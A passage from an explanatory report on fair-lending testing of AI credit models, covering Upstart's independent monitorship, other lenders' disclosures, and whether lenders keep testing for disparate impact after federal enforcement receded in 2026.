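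Upstart adopted most of the monitor's other recommendations, including a search for alternatives whenever a group's ratio falls below 0.90. It also developed a method based on adversarial debiasing but, because of operating costs, planned to use it for ordinary disparities only when the ratio was below 0.80. Between 0.80 and 0.90, it planned to rely on a more traditional search. Upstart says its approach can reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this. On its website, Upstart describes the audit as having reached a "successful conclusion", which leaves out the disagreement over the standard for when it must adopt a fairer model.

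### What other lenders have disclosed

Public evidence this detailed from a working credit model is rare. Relman Colfax suspected that many other companies would not have shared similar information. *The tech Upgrade plans to use to keep AI-based lending fair* (Crosman, January 2024) reported that Upgrade, an online lender, had hired a vendor called FairPlay to test its models on past data and monitor them. The report shows that a lender was willing to pay for testing, but it doesn't show whether the testing changed the lender's decisions.

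Lenders' accounts of their testing also need outside checks. In February 2020, a group of senators asked six companies, including the student lender Earnest, how they used education data and tested for discrimination. All six responded, according to Senator Warren's office. Earnest still faced the Massachusetts claims it settled in 2025, which suggests that answering such questions does not protect a lender from later claims that it tested too little.

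### Whether lenders now test less

If examinations were the main reason for testing, lenders have less reason to test now that federal agencies have stopped enforcing disparate impact. A lawyer at one institution told Black and colleagues that it would not review its models at all without the legal risk. But the interviews ended before the 2026 rule, so they don't show how lenders responded to it.

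The more recent evidence is indirect. *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban* (Place, 2026) reports that some banks had already ended special purpose credit programs when the administration issued guidance against them in August 2026. Some banks therefore react to signals from the government before they have to. However, those programs openly favored particular groups and carried their own growing legal risk, so a bank could end them and still test its models.

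Lawyers have given lenders reasons to keep testing for disparate impact. Venable advised them in May 2026 not to scrap the testing immediately. Steptoe argues in *CFPB finalizes rule narrowing fair lending regulations* that the risk has moved from federal supervision to state enforcement and private lawsuits. California's legislature has since passed a bill to strengthen the state's enforcement (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*).

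State cases could partly replace federal pressure. One lawyer in the interview study recalled a fair lending team that used each new settlement to argue for higher standards within the company. But occasional settlements give a lender less reason to keep its records ready than examinations it expects every few years.

Federal bank regulators still take some interest in lenders' models. In June 2026, *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, were questioning banks closely about AI. Those questions may be about accuracy and security rather than racial disparities. A lender could also keep its testing team but search less thoroughly for alternatives, and outsiders would struggle to notice because examinations are confidential.
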